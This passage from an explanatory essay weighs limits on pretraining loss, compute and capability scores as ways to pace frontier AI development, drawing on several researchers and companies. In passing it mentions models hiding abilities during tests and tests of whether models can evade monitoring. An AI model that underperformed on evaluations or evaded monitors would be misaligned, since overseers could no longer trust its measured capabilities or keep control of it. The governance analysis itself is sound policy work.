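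When the teams prepare methods for later, the company falls behind for a year and then catches up all at once. Larsen and colleagues call such stored progress an overhang, and warn that someone could also leak or steal the methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI's curve already shows something similar, though no limit was in place. gw's default hypothesis, not offered as an established fact, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay that creates an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

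A limit therefore steers research towards whatever it leaves out, whereas a benchmark steers it towards what it measures. A developer approaching a limit also has a reason to make its model look worse than it is, instead of better, as with a benchmark. A loss limit would affect only the few companies close to it, while public benchmarks seem to constrain doctoral students more than rich companies.

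A limit can also become less effective without anyone trying to evade it, as compute thresholds do when methods improve. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such thresholds suited regulators because bigger training runs needed scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released that year had used less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapidly improving algorithms. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its runs small to escape the laws, and since June it had been asking for a threshold ten times lower.

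### Requirements for a better limit

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a related plan to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Tightening the limit must substantially slow progress. It must still do so when companies rearrange or rename their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts must also mostly agree on how to apply it. A loss limit would do fairly well on expert agreement once everyone used the same test set, but poorly on resisting avoidance.

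The example of the invented company suggests further conditions. The measure has to cover every kind of work the teams could switch to, and restrict the methods they store up as well as the models they train. It should be hard to make a model look weaker than it is. Ideally, the warning would also come before anyone starts to use the model. No single candidate meets all of these conditions.

| What the limit applies to | Covers reinforcement learning | Warns before later training | Main way around it |
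|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | No | Yes | Raise the loss without weakening the finished model |
| Capability score | Yes | No | Hide abilities during tests |
| Computing power spent on capabilities | Yes | Yes | Label the work as something else |

A limit on computing power would best prevent redirection, because it slows both research and training. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that matters. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not use its remaining computers for safety. The limit also creates an overhang of its own. Larsen and colleagues note that a company could switch its computers back to capabilities research, and progress would jump.

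Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing AI down. They think current pretrained models may already be strong enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more powerful systems despite the limit. They still favour adopting it, because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one, and they would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. Adopting it seems right provided it doesn't become an excuse for having no other limits, a risk they expect to be smaller than the benefit.

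Any limit also has to be set at a particular level. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither loss nor a capability index has natural units, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to choose the last safe value, but a small one for people like Larsen and colleagues, who want to slow down immediately and would set the limit at the level of the current leading models.

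Deciding when to lift the limit is harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to today's monitors, leaves open how well the new monitors would have to work and, as Larsen and colleagues point out, who would judge them.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Kaplan would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power. Using several measures makes a limit harder to get around, but it gives the companies more to dispute.

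Both companies have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to their own staff's. These evaluators could check all the measures without publishing them, so a limit need not give rivals the information Pachocki worried about. Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators' verdict.

By 5 December, the exchange had produced two loss curves but no agreed limit. The clearest restraint came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He announced the delay before Anthropic had published its losses, and it had a fixed minimum length that did not depend on a measured value.
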